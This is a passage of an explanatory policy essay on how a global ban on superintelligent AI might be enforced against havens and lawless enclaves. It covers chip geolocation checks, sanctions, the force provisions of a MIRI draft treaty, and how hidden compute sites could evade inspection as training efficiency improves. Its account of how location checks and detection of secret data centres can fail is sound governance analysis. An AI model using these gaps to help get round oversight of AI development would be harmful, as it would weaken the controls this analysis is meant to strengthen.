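Precision would be another problem near a border. One proposed check measures how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a computer at a known location. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an error of one millisecond in the round trip could misplace the chip by up to 100 kilometres. Such a check could show that a chip had left Singapore, but not whether it was in Shwe Kokko or across the narrow river in Thailand.

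### Sanctions and force

Sanctions work best on people who need the sanctioning country's banks, customers or suppliers. American sanctions did little visible damage to Zhao Wei because the Golden Triangle zone depended on Chinese money and customers. If China also imposed sanctions, an enclave would have far fewer alternatives. A government or criminal group that trained AI for its own use would still be less vulnerable than a business, because it would not need to sell anything.

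The MIRI draft also allows members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, whether a state or some other group controls it. Members would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and they could not permanently occupy the land. Thai soldiers still held O'Smach nine months after capturing it, which shows how difficult leaving can be when governments disagree about what happened.

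The legal basis for using force is weak if the host has not agreed. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many states reject that a distant threat is enough to justify force. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but this would not bind a non-member. Bombing a casino town would also endanger thousands of people who had nothing to do with AI, and possibly captive workers.

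### The case that havens would undermine a ban

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that Chinese companies would take about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one such exception to a ban on superintelligence would be too many.

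Better training methods make the problem worse. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need 16 in less than four years. Monitoring under the agreement would then have to extend to equipment it currently leaves out, and eventually perhaps to home computers.

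The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance. Secret projects should be easier to notice because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the field. But AI systems are likely to automate more of the research, so a small group in an enclave might eventually need fewer experts.

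Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the amount of computing required shrinks, detecting hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. They add that inspectors could not rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the operators hid them. Their finding suggests that a tolerant host might shelter a site in an enclave for a long time before anyone had enough evidence to act.

### The case that enclaves depend on powerful neighbours

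The opposing view starts from the premise that many enclaves last because a stronger power finds them useful or not worth the trouble of closing. Crisis Group's account of China's selective enforcement and the Karen Peace Support Network's account of Shwe Kokko's support from Myanmar's generals imply this, though neither is about AI.

The quick closures of Boten and O'Smach support this. Governments would presumably try harder against an AI site they believed threatened their survival than against gambling or fraud. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most other countries and suppress AI development in the rest.

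An AI operator would also find it harder to recover from a raid than a scam operator, who can buy new phones and start again in the next town. If chip controls worked, the owner of a seized data centre might be unable to replace its accelerators at any price. Even a site that was never raided would decline, since the drafters expect AI chips to last only a few years. These are inferences from the proposed controls, because nobody has yet tried to close an AI enclave.

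The weak point in this argument is that neighbours may not stay motivated to enforce the ban. Casinos returned to Mong La once China let gamblers cross the border, and Thailand's blockade of Shwe Kokko leaked partly because Thai traders were making money. A government that wanted an advantage in AI might also protect an enclave while publicly supporting the ban. Fear of AI could keep governments alert for longer than fear of fraud has, but after ten years of a successful ban, the danger might seem remote.

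### How the two views fit together

The disagreement depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. If it needs 100,000 accelerators, an enclave could not realistically power it without a national grid. If it needs 1,000 or 10,000, an enclave with armed protection could be useful, and pressure from neighbours would matter a lot.

Restrictions on research affect how long training will keep needing many chips. Parshall assumes that methods would improve by 50 per cent a year under a strict agreement. At that rate, a run that needs 1,000 chips today would need only 16 in about ten years, compared with less than four years at the faster rate. Powerful neighbours could probably close most AI enclaves during that time if they wanted to. Once 16 chips were enough, a developer could hide them in an ordinary office and would have little reason to pay a militia for protection.
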